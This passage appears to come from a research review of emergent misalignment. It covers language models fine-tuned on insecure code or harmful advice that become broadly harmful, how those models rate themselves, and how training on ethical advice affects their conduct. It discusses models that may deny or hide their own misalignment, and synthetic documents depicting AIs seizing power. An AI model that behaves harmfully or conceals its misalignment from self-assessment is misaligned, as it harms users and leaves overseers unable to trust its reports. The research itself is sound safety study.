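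The documents about well-behaved AIs gave no protection against emergent misalignment. If narrow harmful training works by raising the odds that the Assistant is malicious, a model that starts with much lower odds should take longer to become misaligned. Perhaps the harmful data outweighed any starting point, or fine-tuning may affect links between traits that the documents left unchanged.

Because the four models differ only in text about AIs, comparing them cannot show whether text about people would have had the same effect. Testing this would require replacing the AIs in the synthetic documents with human employees facing the same choices. Self-representation is also not needed to explain the results, since a model that predicts AI assistants will seize power can apply that prediction to any character labeled an AI assistant.

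### How misaligned models describe themselves

If a changed picture of itself drives a model's misbehavior, the model's self-description should change too. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* reports that this happened in only half of the cases tested. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. They then showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more:

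| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also had to pick their own answer out of each pair. The one trained on financial advice identified 99% of its very harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code identified only 14% of its very harmful answers, but 97% of its harmless ones. In a preliminary analysis of the models' activations, the directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles.

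So a model can be broadly harmful without describing itself that way. This is the best evidence against a strong version of the self-representation account, in which the model must first conclude that it is bad. The evidence is not conclusive, because a deceptive character would also deny being misaligned. Insecure code and subtly harmful advice are examples of hiding harm from a user, so training on them could teach the model to hide its own misalignment. Researchers could test this by looking for signs of deception in the model's activations while it describes itself.

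Self-descriptions can also improve faster than conduct. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 models of three sizes on wrong trivia answers and then retrained them on correct ones. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, while the models' ratings of their own misalignment fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Part of the gap arises because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each question. The two measures still had a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models, but these included models from before and after the harmful training, so any two measures that the training changed would tend to correlate.

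Changing the self-description directly gives better evidence. The six-dataset study trained some models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious. When this training came before the harmful training, the models later rated themselves as more misaligned, but their rate of harmful answers hardly changed. When it came after, both their self-rated misalignment and their rate of harmful answers fell. Examples in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so the claim of consciousness probably did not cause the reduction.

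That result suggests that a model's self-description can change without much effect on its conduct, but claiming to be conscious is different from claiming to be cruel. The most direct test would still be to hold the model's self-description fixed during harmful training without giving it any examples of good conduct.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Training on good behavior also provides evidence on this question. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehavior. The training data showed users facing the dilemmas, but the test gave the model itself a chance to misbehave.

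People can give excellent moral advice and ignore it themselves, so this transfer was not guaranteed. It fits the prediction that strengthening one good trait also strengthens others the model has learned to associate with it. In human writing, a thoughtful adviser is usually a decent person, and a model that has learned this would predict that the same adviser behaves well under pressure. Shared directions could also explain the transfer, if the model uses the same representation of harm to judge a user's options and its own.

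A third explanation is that the model might learn that it is the kind of AI that cares about ethics, because the assistant gives the advice. To test this separately, researchers could train one model on advice in the assistant's voice and another on the same dilemmas, reasoning and advice in the voice of a human newspaper columnist. If both models' behavior when tempted improved equally, learning how a good person reasons would be enough to produce the effect. If only the first model improved, the effect would depend on the advice coming from the assistant.
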